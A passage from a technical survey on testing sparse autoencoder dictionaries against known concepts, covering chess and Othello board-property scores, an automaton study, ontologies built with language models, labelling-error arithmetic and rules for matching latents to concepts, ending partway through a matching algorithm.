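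When latent 172 is active at all, there is also a 79% chance of a black bishop on g4, and above half the latent's maximum the chance is 98%. At that threshold, the reconstruction rule would infer both the bishop and the white knight on f3 from the same latent. A reader of the blog post asked whether the latent might be tied to a chess opening. If so, the dictionary would get credit for the knight's position without having a latent that means "white knight on f3".

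The coloured shapes from the discussion of the SAE loss are a simpler example of this. If all four combinations are equally common, the merged latent for red circles detects "red" with precision 1 and recall 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. The best F1 for each of the other three properties is also 0.67. The merged dictionary therefore has a coverage of 0.67 but a perfect reconstruction score. Coverage distinguishes it from the dictionary with separate latents for red, blue, circle and square, which has the same reconstruction score.

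### Results and the gap to linear probes

The table shows the best scores that Karvonen and colleagues obtained for the pieces on the board. For the control in the first row, they trained SAEs on a network with random weights.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
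| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These are the best results from hundreds of SAEs, so a typical SAE would do worse, and the best coverage and best reconstruction may come from different SAEs. The paper's breakdown by property also gives 0.41 and 0.67 for the chess board instead of 0.48 and 0.85, an unexplained inconsistency.

Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many latents detect arrangements such as "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3". Such a latent has high precision for each piece but misses most positions that contain only one of them.

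The probes show that nearly all the information about individual squares is in the activation vectors, so the low coverage isn't due to the network failing to track the board. The SAEs could have missed directions the network uses. The network could also work partly with arrangements of pieces, and the probes pick out single squares because researchers trained them to. Karvonen accepts that a faithful SAE might have a coverage well below 1, and that nobody knows the maximum. Researchers can change the network's moves using the probes' directions, which is some evidence that the network uses information about single squares.

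The gap in reconstruction is smaller, 0.85 against 0.98 in chess. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that SAEs don't capture all the information in the network's representation, but they stress that the result depends on how one reads the board from the latents. A latent with a precision of 0.94 contributes nothing under their rule, and neither does a group of latents that is reliable only when they fire together. A probe trained on the latents could use both, so some of the missing information may be in the dictionary.

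Part of the coverage gap for Othello may come from how the score is averaged. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) reused the evaluation code in *From States to Dynamics* and report that it scores only the 128 properties for discs but divides by 192, which includes 64 for empty squares. Coverage then cannot exceed 128/192, or 0.667. If Karvonen and colleagues' 0.52 came from the same division, the average over the scored properties would be 0.78, and the random network's 0.27 would become about 0.41. The probes' 0.99 is above the maximum, so it must come from a different calculation and in that case would not be directly comparable with the 0.52.

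### Strategy properties

Coverage of the strategy properties varies widely, as this selection shows.

| Property | Best latent, trained network | Best latent, random network | Linear probe, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| In check | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| En passant capture available | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| Player has a queen | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Player can give check | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
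| Fork | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Pin | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The en passant result is the most impressive. This pawn capture is rare, it is possible only directly after a particular move, and the random network gives almost no help with it. The perfect score for check is less impressive, because the notation marks a check with a plus sign, which the network could copy from the text.

A score of 0.96 for the queen means little because a random network scores 0.93. Karvonen and colleagues explain that some properties correlate with the move number or with patterns in the notation, such as "0-0" for castling. For "can give check", the random network's best latent scores higher than a probe on the same network, and the probe's score is 0.19. The base rate could explain this. If the property held in 35% of positions, a latent that was always on would have an F1 of 0.52.

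Even the probes on the trained network do poorly on forks and pins. The network may represent these properties nonlinearly or not at all, so their low coverage is weak evidence against the SAEs.

### What the scores add, and their limits

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a measure of progress in training SAEs, and they tested it on a new training method called p-annealing. This method replaces the sum of the strengths z in the sparsity penalty with the sum of zᵖ, and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. As p approaches 0, zᵖ approaches 1 for every active latent, so the penalty comes closer to L0.

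SAEs trained with p-annealing scored about the same on L0 and loss recovered as Gated SAEs, a design that needs more compute because it decides separately which latents are active and how strong they are. On coverage and reconstruction, the p-annealing SAEs scored higher in many comparisons. SAEs with 8,192 latents also scored higher than those with 4,096 on these new measures, while the older measures showed no difference. Some of that advantage may be due to chance, because a wider dictionary has more latents from which to pick the best match for each property.

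Karvonen and colleagues say the main limit of their measures is that researchers choose the properties. A latent that represents a real strategic idea doesn't raise the score if nobody listed that idea. The chess network also estimates how skilled the players are, which no board property describes, and many of its latents respond to surface features such as particular tokens. The measures apply only to two games and two small networks, and the best SAE for chess may not be the best for a language model. They also don't test whether the latents are useful for tasks such as controlling the network.

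### Board games since 2024

The 2024 results predate several of the SAE designs now in use, and later studies have reused the test with mixed success. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka SAEs performed comparably to ReLU, p-annealed, Gated and TopK SAEs on the chess test up to an L0 of about 150, and got somewhat worse above that. An L0 of 150 is already large for activation vectors of 512 numbers. The paper's main analysis uses a language model, Gemma 2 2B.

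This contrasts with SynthSAEBench, where Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1. The difference may be due to the lack of hierarchy among the piece-on-square properties. "White knight on f3" isn't a more specific version of another property on the list, so there is little opportunity for the feature absorption that Matryoshka training is meant to prevent.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, measured the coverage of a network's own neurons, without an SAE. They trained 8-layer chess transformers with different widths of MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. With 8,192 neurons in each MLP, coverage in the sixth layer was 0.53. A narrower network with an SAE of 4,096 latents and a similar total number of parameters had coverage of 0.45. Coverage is based on the best match, so the wide network benefited from having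 twice as many units to choose from.

Cao and colleagues compared eight types of SAE on the Othello network at similar sparsity (L0 between 184 and 260). Reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, so dictionaries with similar L0 can differ greatly in what a person could read from them. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the design, because five of the SAEs came from Karvonen and colleagues' release, while Cao and colleagues trained the other three on rescaled activation vectors.

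In their main experiment, they replaced one move in a real game with an illegal one, such as a move to an occupied square, and measured how far the activation vector moved from each token to the next. These steps tended to be shorter than usual around an illegal move. A detector based on this pattern, which needs no labels of illegal moves, had an AUROC of about 0.68 on the raw activation vectors. The AUROC rose to about 0.75 when the steps were measured on the strengths of a Gated SAE's latents, but only some of the eight SAEs beat the raw vectors. A linear probe reached 0.94. The detector uses all the latents at once, so an improvement doesn't show that any single latent represents an illegal move.

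### An automaton with 100 states

Tamkin and colleagues tested codebooks against known states in 2023. They used a finite-state machine, a system that is always in one of a fixed number of states. Theirs had 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and moved from each state to one of 10 others with equal probability. A transformer with four layers and 128-dimensional activation vectors learned to predict the resulting sequences one digit at a time. The input "18, 00, 39" became six tokens, and the network had to infer which pairs of digits formed a state.

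In the last three MLP layers, Tamkin and colleagues found codes that fire on the second digit of a particular state. They also found codes for combinations of a state and the first digit of the next one. There are 686 possible combinations but only 128 outputs in an MLP layer, so the combinations can't each have their own neuron. The state codes had an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the most precise neuron at the same recall as each code.

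They also tested whether the codes affect the network's behaviour. On 500 random transitions, they replaced the active state codes in the MLP layers with the codes for another state. The network's next-digit predictions shifted almost entirely to those of the substituted state. Changing a single MLP layer had a much smaller effect, because several layers store the state.

The 97.1% precision is an average over codes that Tamkin and colleagues had already identified as state codes, so it doesn't measure how many of the 100 states have a code of their own. Adding codebooks also reduced the share of valid transitions the network generated, from 96.8% to 63.7% in the version they analysed, which chose a single code at each codebook. Choosing 128 codes at a time raised the share to 95.8%, but the reported precision and code-swap results are for the single-code version.

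In later layers, more codes fired for several states. The states that shared a code tended to have similar next-token predictions, so the network may have stopped distinguishing states it no longer needed to tell apart. A score based on the automaton's 100 true states would count every shared code as an error, even though those states may not be the categories the network uses at that layer.

### When the network cannot know the state

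*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) studies hidden Markov models, in which the input does not determine the state as it does in chess, Othello and Tamkin and colleagues' automaton. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol in each. The same symbol can come from several states. The paper's hidden Markov models had four states and six symbols. Even in the easy version, where each state has fairly distinctive symbols, an ideal observer of the earlier symbols would guess the current state correctly only 56% of the time.

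He trained small two-layer transformers on the symbols, grouped their activation vectors into four clusters, and used labels to match each cluster to a state. Then he counted how often one cluster followed another and compared these frequencies with the true transition probabilities. He measured the error as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two agree exactly. He repeated the procedure with an SAE, with an untrained transformer and with shuffled cluster labels.

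| Version | Trained network | With SAE | Untrained network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.258 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.416 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, the clusters recover the transitions well, but clusters from an untrained network do almost as well, so the result provides little evidence about what the network learned in training. The trained network's advantage is clearest in the medium version. In the hard version, the clusters are no better than shuffled labels.

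X also replaced activation vectors with the average of a chosen cluster. In the easy and medium versions, this moved the predictions towards the symbols of the matching state. In the hard version, the wrong cluster worked about as well as the right one. The process still has four states in this version, but the network doesn't seem to have four corresponding internal states for a dictionary to find.

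The SAE never improved on the raw activation vectors. However, it had only 128 latents and trained for two passes over about 19,000 activation vectors (480 sequences of 40 symbols). Karvonen and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 300 million tokens, so the negative result may reflect this SAE's limited training.

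## Building an ontology of concepts with language models

Natural language, unlike chess and Othello, has no rules from which a program can compute labels. To test a language model's dictionary, researchers need a list of concepts and a way to decide which texts contain them. An ontology is a list of concepts and the relations between them, most importantly "is a kind of". This relation saves labeling work because a text labeled with one concept can also be given the labels of the broader concepts it belongs to. For example, a spaniel is a kind of dog, so every text about a spaniel is also about a dog.

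### Existing sources of concepts

WordNet, a database of English, groups words that share a sense and links each sense to broader ones. *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extracted hierarchies from WordNet's nouns and from three more specialised sources. In the table, a direct link joins a concept to one immediately above it, and an indirect link joins it to one further up through a chain of direct links.

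| Source | Concepts | Direct links | Indirect links |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet nouns | 74,401 | 75,850 | 587,658 |
| FoodOn (food) | 30,963 | 36,486 | 438,266 |
| Disease Ontology | 11,157 | 11,180 | 45,383 |
| Schema.org (web data) | 903 | 950 | 1,978 |

A WordNet noun has about nine broader concepts on average, so a text labelled with one specific concept also gets about nine broader labels. But the hierarchy comes without labelled texts, and searching for the words is a poor substitute because many words have several senses. Some ontologies also contain concepts that few readers could recognise in a text. *Towards Ontology Construction with Language Models* (Funk, Hosemann et al., 2023) gives the example of "Parameter (observable entity)" from the medical ontology SNOMED CT.

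Encyclopedic categories do come with texts. DBpedia, a dataset derived from Wikipedia, assigns articles to classes in a hierarchy, but a class describes the subject of the whole article. If an article about a river also discusses bridges but has no label for them, a test would count a correct firing of a "bridge" latent as an error. Researchers can also take only the hierarchy from a knowledge base. In *TaxoSAE*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew on Freebase and ConceptNet for two taxonomies of 27 and 26 concepts, which they built into SAEs during training.

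People label annotated corpora for their own purposes, so the labels cover only what the annotators cared about. The New York Times Annotated Corpus contains 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007, with manually reviewed tags. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses the tags that Stack Exchange forum members gave their posts, such as "baseball". *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) also relies on annotated data. A forum member may discuss baseball without adding the tag, so a missing tag is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

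A language model can propose concepts for almost any domain, define them and write texts that contain them, but any of its concepts, links or labels may be wrong. Some researchers therefore combine language models with other sources. *CE-Bench* (2025), a test for SAEs, filtered 117 million Wikidata entries down to about 16,000 well-known subjects, drew 1,000 at random and reviewed them by hand. GPT-4.1 then wrote five pairs of contrasting stories for each subject.

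### A procedure in nine steps

An ontology for testing a dictionary could be built as follows, with drinks as the domain and coffee as one of the concepts.

1. Fix the scope: the domain, the kind of text and how specific the concepts should be.
2. Elicit candidates by asking a language model for kinds of drink, then for kinds of each kind.
3. Ask "is a kind of" questions about pairs of candidates, such as whether espresso is a kind of coffee.
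4. Merge duplicates, such as "iced coffee" and "ice coffee".
5. Write a membership rule for each concept that settles borderline cases.
6. Produce texts that contain the concept, texts that don't, and near-miss pairs that differ in little else.
7. Label natural text using the rule.
8. Have people check a sample of the labels.
9. Freeze the concepts, rules and labels before testing any dictionary.

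Funk and colleagues carried out the first four steps using GPT-3.5. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write texts with and without a concept, including difficult negatives. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) used one to label natural text. None of these studies carried out the whole procedure. Detailed membership rules, human checks of the labels for each concept, and a complete freeze are proposals, although parts of them have precedents.

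### Eliciting concepts and finding their place

Funk and colleagues' program starts from one seed concept, such as "Drinks". It asks GPT-3.5 whether the concept has generally accepted subcategories and, if so, which are the most important. It repeats this for each new concept. A single answer would leave out too many subcategories, so the program generates just the first token of the list 100 times, with settings that make the answers vary. It then requests a full list starting with each token that appeared often enough.

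The minimum frequency is a trade-off between missing concepts and including irrelevant ones. For goats, a minimum of 20 out of 100 gave a hierarchy of 24 concepts, with nothing below "Show Goats". At 10, "Nigerian Dwarf Show Goats" appeared. At 5, the hierarchy also included "Coat color/pattern", which isn't a kind of goat.

Four further questions filter the candidates: whether a candidate is an instance instead of a subcategory, whether it is a part, whether it belongs to the seed concept, and whether it belongs to the concept that produced it. The first two are needed because GPT-3.5 had listed Yale University as a kind of university and toes as a kind of foot. For buildings, the filter rejected 624 candidates, and the final hierarchy had 402 concepts. Each question includes short descriptions of the concepts because names alone could lead the program out of the domain, from "Tree" to "Apple"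 to "iPad".

To place a new concept, the program searches the ontology from the top down for all broader concepts. If iced coffee is not a kind of beer, the program can skip everything below beer. A similar search from the bottom up finds narrower concepts. When the search finds that two concepts are each a kind of the other, the program checks whether people typically use their names interchangeably, and merges the concepts if they do. This catches many duplicates, but "Nigerian Dwarf" and "Dwarf Nigerian" remained separate.

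Skipping branches works only if "is a kind of" is transitive, and GPT-3.5's answers were sometimes not transitive. It classed hospitals as healthcare facilities and healthcare facilities as commercial buildings, but did not class hospitals as commercial buildings. Funk and colleagues impose transitivity. In an ontology used for labelling, that would make every text about a hospital a positive example of "commercial building". A latent that fired on all other commercial buildings would then appear to miss hospitals, which researchers could mistake for feature absorption.

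The nine published hierarchies contain 5,138 concepts and cost about $44 in API fees. Funk and colleagues had no ground truth for computing precision or recall, so they judged the hierarchies by inspection and found them reasonable but incomplete. For example, the program listed "Miniature Nubian" but never the Nubian, a more important breed of goat. They also noticed a bias towards the United States, with "Chai Tea" treated as a synonym of "Spiced Tea", although in many countries chai just means tea.

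### Newer methods for building hierarchies

Later work compares hierarchies made by language models with existing ones. *Controlled Knowledge Engineering for Taxonomy Induction with Tool-Grounded LLM Agents* (Limniatis, Schaarmann and colleagues, 2026) presents TIGA, a system that is given a root concept and a complete list of the other concepts and has to arrange them in a tree. The language model edits the tree through a fixed set of tools, records its edits and reasons, and can revise its own rules for organising the tree as it works. *BoostTaxo* (2026) proposes another method that needs no labelled examples.

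The table compares TIGA with generating the whole tree from a single prompt that includes five worked examples. Both methods use the open model Gemma 4 31B. "Direct" is the F1 for links between a concept and its immediate parent, and "all" also includes links to more distant ancestors. "Testing a dictionary against a hierarchy of concepts" covers how to score such links.

| Hierarchies | Average size | Single prompt, direct | Single prompt, all | TIGA, direct | TIGA, all |
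|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 21 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| DBLP (computer science) | 91 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| TExEval-2 (science, food, environment) | 94 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Google product categories | 90 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

TIGA does much better than a single prompt, but a simpler method that builds the tree one layer at a time scored 0.78 for all links on DBLP, slightly above TIGA. Limniatis and colleagues also tried two stronger models on five of the TExEval-2 hierarchies, and the stronger of the two brought little further improvement over the other.

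Distant ancestors matter more than immediate parents for passing labels upwards. If the tree places espresso directly under drinks instead of under coffee, texts about espresso still get the label "drink" but lose "coffee". But an F1 of about 0.85 for all links still leaves enough errors to affect many labels. Some of these errors may be defensible alternatives. Funk and colleagues point out that goats can be grouped by breed or by use, and the better choice depends on the purpose.

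The scores may also overstate how well the system would do in a new domain, since models have probably seen WordNet and Google's product categories in training. The system receives the complete list of concepts, so the test doesn't measure whether a language model would have come up with them itself. When the model writes a tree as ordinary text, it can still leave out listed concepts or invent new ones, which is why TIGA works through tools.

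Having a language model review the tree doesn't reliably fix it. When Limniatis and colleagues added a reviewer and allowed up to three rounds of corrections, the F1 for direct links rose from 0.67 to 0.74 on WordNet but fell slightly on TExEval-2. Some trees still failed the review after the third round.

### Finding concepts in the texts themselves

Asking a language model for kinds of drink produces concepts that may never occur in the test texts. Dataset featurization avoids this problem by starting from the texts. Bravansky and colleagues define a feature as a statement about a text that a language model judges true or false. Their method has three stages.

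In the first stage, GPT-4o compares each text with five others and proposes five features that distinguish it, so 500 texts give about 2,500 proposals. The second stage groups similar proposals into as many clusters as there are texts and keeps one proposal from each cluster. GPT-4o then decides which features are true of each text, and the method discards any feature that is true of fewer than 5% of the texts. The last stage adds features one at a time, each time picking the one that most improves Llama 3.1 8B's predictions of the texts when the prompt includes the names of each text's true features.

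Bravansky and colleagues tested whether the features matched known classes in DBpedia, the New York Times corpus and Amazon reviews (classed by product category). From each dataset they drew three sets of 500 texts, each with 100 texts from each of five classes. Their main measure, class coverage, is the highest correlation between each class and any feature, averaged over the classes. For example, if a feature is true of 80 of the 100 texts in a class and 20 of the 400 others, the correlation is 0.75.

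The method did better than asking GPT-4o directly for 50 features based on 100 sample texts. Its class coverage was higher, and a classifier using its features predicted the classes more accurately. It reached 95% of its peak on both measures with half as many features as direct prompting needed. Claude 3.5 Haiku also found the meaning of more classes in the method's feature descriptions. The last stage was crucial for beating direct prompting.

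This is good evidence that a language model can rediscover broad categories that people use. It is weaker evidence that a model can build an ontology of thousands of concepts, because each test had only five classes and each class made up a fifth of the texts. The 5% minimum would remove most of the specific concepts in ordinary text unless researchers lowered it. Like the SAE loss, the last stage also rewards features that help reproduce the data, so an ontology selected this way might favour the same convenient combinations as the dictionary it was meant to test.

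### Membership rules and test texts

Labelling texts consistently requires more than a concept's name. A rule for "coffee" must specify whether the concept includes coffee beans, decaffeinated coffee and a café where somebody orders tea. Funk and colleagues' program writes a brief description of each concept, while Bravansky and colleagues use a short statement. Neither lists all the borderline cases, though such a list would give two labellers the best chance of agreeing.

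The rule also has to specify whether it applies to a whole text or to single tokens. Most language models process text from left to right, so the activation vector for a word can't depend on later words. Jørgensen and Hansen give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model has received the same input in both sentences when it reaches "bar". A rule that labels the first "bar" as a pub and the second as a piece of metal would require a distinction that no latent could make at that token.

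Wu and colleagues label whole passages. For each concept, gpt-4o-mini writes positive examples by responding to instructions and working the concept into its responses. The ordinary negatives are the studied model's responses to instructions that don't mention the concept. For the difficult negatives, gpt-4o-mini finds words that are related to the concept but have another sense, and writes responses that use them in that sense. For coffee, this could produce a text about Java the programming language. Each concept has 144 passages for training and about 72 for evaluation.

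These difficult negatives test word senses but not closely related concepts, such as tea when the concept is coffee. An ontology provides related concepts, and He and colleagues use siblings, which are concepts with the same parent, as hard negatives. The procedure's near-miss pairs would go further by changing only the concept, such as replacing coffee with tea in an otherwise identical story. These pairs can also serve as causal tests, which "Testing whether a matched latent tracks and controls its concept" discusses.

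### How SAEs did on AxBench

Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website with descriptions of latents in publicly available SAEs. Language models, mostly gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4o-mini, wrote these descriptions. Each concept therefore began as a description of one latent in the SAEs being tested.

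The table gives the average AUROC for detecting the concepts. Difference in means is the direction from the average activation vector of the negative texts to that of the positive texts. Bag of words is a classifier whose only input is the passage's word counts.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Prompted language model | 0.929 |
| SAE, latent selected with labels | 0.917 |
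| Bag of words | 0.914 |
| SAE, latent that supplied the concept | 0.695 |

The latents did poorly at detecting the concepts in their own descriptions. But when Wu and colleagues used the training passages to select the latent with the highest AUROC for each concept, the score on new passages rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries usually contained a latent that could distinguish passages with the concept from those without it, but it was often not the latent whose description supplied the concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions are partly responsible, since they tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

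The improved score still doesn't show that the selected latents represent the concepts. Word counts alone did almost as well, despite the difficult negatives. A latent for a common keyword could account for much of the score.

A detector could also separate the positives from the ordinary negatives by style, because they come from different models, or by genre, which can differ too. If a concept belongs to programming, its positives are responses to programming instructions, while only about 15% of the ordinary negatives are. A detector that recognised code perfectly but nothing else would have an AUROC of 0.85 + 0.15/2, or about 0.93, against those negatives.

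Researchers could make the clues less useful by having the same model write all the texts in matching genres and by banning obvious keywords from some positive examples. A text might describe somebody grinding beans and waiting for the espresso machine without using the word "coffee". If a bag-of-words classifier still performed well, they could rewrite the texts for that concept before testing any SAE.

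### How labelling errors limit the score

Natural text avoids the writer's habits, but somebody has to label it. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 texts contain a concept, and that a language model labeling them all finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly marks 1% of the other 9,900 as containing it. The model labels 98.9% of the texts correctly. Now suppose that one latent fires on exactly the 100 texts with the concept.

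| | Labelled as containing it | Labelled as not containing it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Latent silent | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Against these labels, the latent has a precision of 90/100, or 0.90, a recall of 90/189, or 0.48, and an F1 of only about 0.62. The AUROC is about 0.74, so changing the measure doesn't solve the problem. If a study reported these numbers without the labeller's error rates, readers would think the dictionary had a mediocre latent for the concept.

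More generally, if a share p of the texts contain the concept, and the labeller finds a share r of them and wrongly marks a share f of the others, a perfect latent scores

F1 = 2pr / (p + pr + (1 − p)f)

When a concept is rare, wrong marks lower the score more than missed texts do, because most texts don't contain the concept and each one could be wrongly marked. In the example, cutting the rate of wrong marks from 1% to 0.1% would raise the score to about 0.90. Finding all 100 texts while still wrongly marking 1% of the rest would raise it only to about 0.67.

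Labelling errors can also give the wrong latent a higher score. Suppose the labeller marked every text containing the word "coffee", so that it missed 10 texts about espresso that never use the word and wrongly marked 99 texts about things like coffee tables. A latent that fired whenever the word appeared would score 1, while a latent that correctly identified every text about the drink would score 0.62. So 0.62 is not an upper limit for latents that repeat the labeller's mistakes.

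### Unnatural frequencies

If half of the 10,000 texts contained the concept, the same labeller would find 4,500 of the 5,000 and wrongly mark 50 of the others. A perfect latent would have an F1 of about 0.94 instead of 0.62. Balanced sets, which are common when a language model writes the texts, can therefore hide labelling errors that would dominate at the concept's natural frequency.

Errors by latents have the same effect. If a latent fired on 90% of the texts with the concept and 1% of the rest, its F1 against perfect labels would also be 0.94 in the balanced set and 0.62 in the natural one. F1 is symmetric between predictions and labels, so it doesn't show whether the latent or the labeller made the mistakes.

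Wu and colleagues tested how well the methods detect rare concepts by adding 3,600 negatives for each concept, so that only about 1% of the passages contained it. The ranking of the methods changed little, and SAEs still did poorly. But ordinary text may contain confusing cases that a generator wouldn't produce, so a concept may be harder to find there even if it is equally rare.

Jørgensen and Hansen correct for frequency in the formula. Stack Exchange tags vary widely in how common they are, which makes their F1 scores hard to compare. The correction multiplies the number of wrong firings by

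(1 − q)p / (q(1 − p))

where p is the tag's actual frequency and q is a reference frequency shared by all tags. In the balanced example, with q at 1%, each wrong firing counts 99 times and the latent's F1 falls from 0.94 to 0.62. Jørgensen and Hansen set q to 0.1% and ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts. Heavy weights make the score sensitive to a few wrong firings, or to a few posts that users forgot to tag.

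They used the tags to relabel latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, and found that these latents could steer the model's output much better than AxBench had suggested, though not as well as prompting. This supports the view that poor descriptions contributed to AxBench's results. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the full method also selects latents by a separate measure of their effect on the output.

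### Checking labels with people

A small random sample is nearly useless for checking the labels of a rare concept, because only about two of 200 texts drawn from the 10,000 would contain it. It is better to check the 189 texts that the labeller marked. If the checkers removed all 99 wrong marks, a perfect latent's F1 would rise to 180/190, or about 0.95. The 10 texts that the labeller missed would still count against it.

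Missed texts are harder to find. Suppose people check 200 of the 9,811 unmarked texts and find none with the concept. At the 95% confidence level, up to about 1.5% of the unmarked texts could still contain it. That is about 146 texts, which is more than the true total of 100. Checkers are more likely to find missed texts if they choose unmarked texts that include related words or that a second labeller has marked. They would then need to account for this selection when estimating how many texts the first labeller missed.

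The checks take a lot of work at scale. At 189 texts per concept, an ontology of 1,000 equally rare concepts would need 189,000 judgements, not counting the search for missed texts. CE-Bench used manual review for its 1,000 subjects, which is a far smaller task. A compromise is to check a random sample of concepts thoroughly, then report the score a perfect latent would get alongside the actual scores.

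### Circularity

Even careful labels can make a test circular if they depend on the dictionary being tested or on one family of models. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from descriptions of SAE latents to make the comparison fair to SAEs. Their list is reasonable for comparing methods on concepts that the SAEs supposedly contain, but it can't be used to estimate how many human concepts a dictionary has missed, because it leaves out any concept without a latent.

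Using the same model, or closely related models, to write the texts, label them and judge the results creates a different kind of circularity. If the model that writes the texts uses "chai" to mean spiced tea, a labelling model from the same family may interpret it that way every time. The consistency would look like evidence that the labels are accurate, but a reader in India might reject many of them. Checking the labels with a second copy of the same model wouldn't expose the mistake.

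Bravansky and colleagues reduce this risk by using models from three companies. GPT-4o proposes and assigns features, Llama selects them, and Claude compares their meanings with those of the classes. More importantly, the classes come from existing datasets. Models from different companies can still share errors because they learn from much of the same text. The language model under study has learned from similar text too, so its dictionary might match an ontology partly because both reflect the same associations. Labels from people who haven't seen the models' answers are a more independent check, and would be most useful for concepts where the models' answers differ.

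Researchers can also introduce circularity by revising an ontology after seeing the results. Suppose a dictionary has a good latent for 600 of 1,000 concepts. If the researchers then decide that 200 of the unmatched concepts were badly defined and remove them, the share of concepts matched rises from 60% to 75% without any change to the dictionary. Some of the removed concepts may be badly defined, but some of the matched ones may be too, and the researchers had no reason to re-examine those.

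Jørgensen and Hansen took a partial precaution against this. They adjusted their method using one layer and seven of their 11 forums, and kept another layer and the other four forums for testing. Researchers would apply the same principle to the ontology by freezing it, which means publishing the concepts, rules and labels before the test. They would put any later corrections in a new version and rescore every dictionary on it.

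## Matching latents to concepts

After labeling, each input has a yes-or-no label for every concept in the ontology and an activation strength for every latent. Researchers need a rule for deciding which latent, if any, represents which concept. The rule determines when a latent counts as firing and whether several latents can represent the same concept. Both choices can change the score of the same dictionary.

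### The firing threshold

The simplest threshold is zero, which means a latent fires on an input whenever its strength is positive. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* uses this threshold for SAEs trained on image models, deliberately ignoring how strongly a latent fires. For example, a latent might fire weakly on dogs and strongly on wolves. A high threshold would isolate the wolves, but no threshold would isolate the dogs, and at zero the latent matches neither well. The paper treats this as a fault in the latent, because one latent should stand for one concept.

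A threshold of zero suits TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, because their encoders already remove weak activations. A standard SAE keeps many weak activations, and these can be mostly errors, as they were for the Arabic latent in Bricken and colleagues' study.

The threshold can also decide which latent becomes the match. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × correct firings / (all firings + positive cases)

Suppose 40 of 1,000 images contain a bicycle. At a threshold of zero, one latent fires on 100 images, 36 of them with a bicycle, so its F1 is 72/140, or 0.51. At half its maximum strength, it fires on 30 images, 27 of them with a bicycle, and its F1 is 54/70, or 0.77. Another latent with an F1 of 0.60 at both thresholds would be the better match at zero but not at half the maximum. In the board-game tests, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues tried ten thresholds and kept the best. The final score then needs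 to be computed on separate data, because thresholds tuned this way partly fit accidents of the sample.

In text, a label may cover a whole passage while each token has its own activation vector. If a passage counts as positive whenever a latent fires anywhere in it, a small error rate per token becomes a much larger one per passage. A latent that mistakenly fires on a random 0.1% of tokens would fire at least once in 12% of 128-token passages. Averaging the latent's activations over the passage doesn't help if the threshold stays at zero, since one firing is enough to make the average positive.

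### One latent per concept

One-to-one matching gives each concept the latent with the highest F1, as the board-game coverage measure does. Despite the name, several concepts can get the same latent. A latent for "yellow" might be the best match for a yellow head, a yellow crown and a yellow throat on a bird. The pairing used to compute MCC in the synthetic tests prevents this, since each latent can appear in only one pair. One-to-one matching also assigns a latent to a concept that the dictionary lacks, so a match means little without its F1 score.

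Feature splitting defeats this rule. Suppose a dictionary has no single latent for "dog", but has n latents for different groups of breeds. Each fires on an equal share of the dogs and on nothing else. Its precision is then 1 and its recall is 1/n, so

F1 = 2 / (n + 1)

The best F1 for a single latent is 0.67 with two such latents, 0.40 with four, and 0.18 with ten, even though the latents together separate dogs from everything else without error.

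The rule may even select a bad latent. Suppose the data contain 100 dogs, and another latent fires on all of them and on 200 other animals. Its F1 is 200/400, or 0.50, which is higher than the F1 of any of the four perfect breed latents. Karvonen and colleagues note that wider SAEs tend to split concepts more finely. A wider dictionary can therefore get a lower one-to-one score because its latents are more specific.

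### Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit

One remedy is to take the k latents with the highest F1 and count the concept as present if any of them fires. (Here k is the size of the group, not the k of a TopK SAE.) But these latents tend to be near-copies of each other. If the two best dog latents both fire on spaniels, the second adds almost nothing. Trying every group would avoid this, but a dictionary of 4,096 latents has about 11 billion groups of three.

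*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* proposes a quicker method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), which builds the group one latent at a time. It tracks a combined prediction and the residual, which is the set of positive cases that no selected latent has covered yet. The algorithm runs as follows for each concept.

1. Start with all positive cases in the residual, a combined prediction of "no" for every input, and an empty group.
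2. Compare every latent with the residual and pick the one with the highest score.
3. Remove from the residual every case on which this latent fires.
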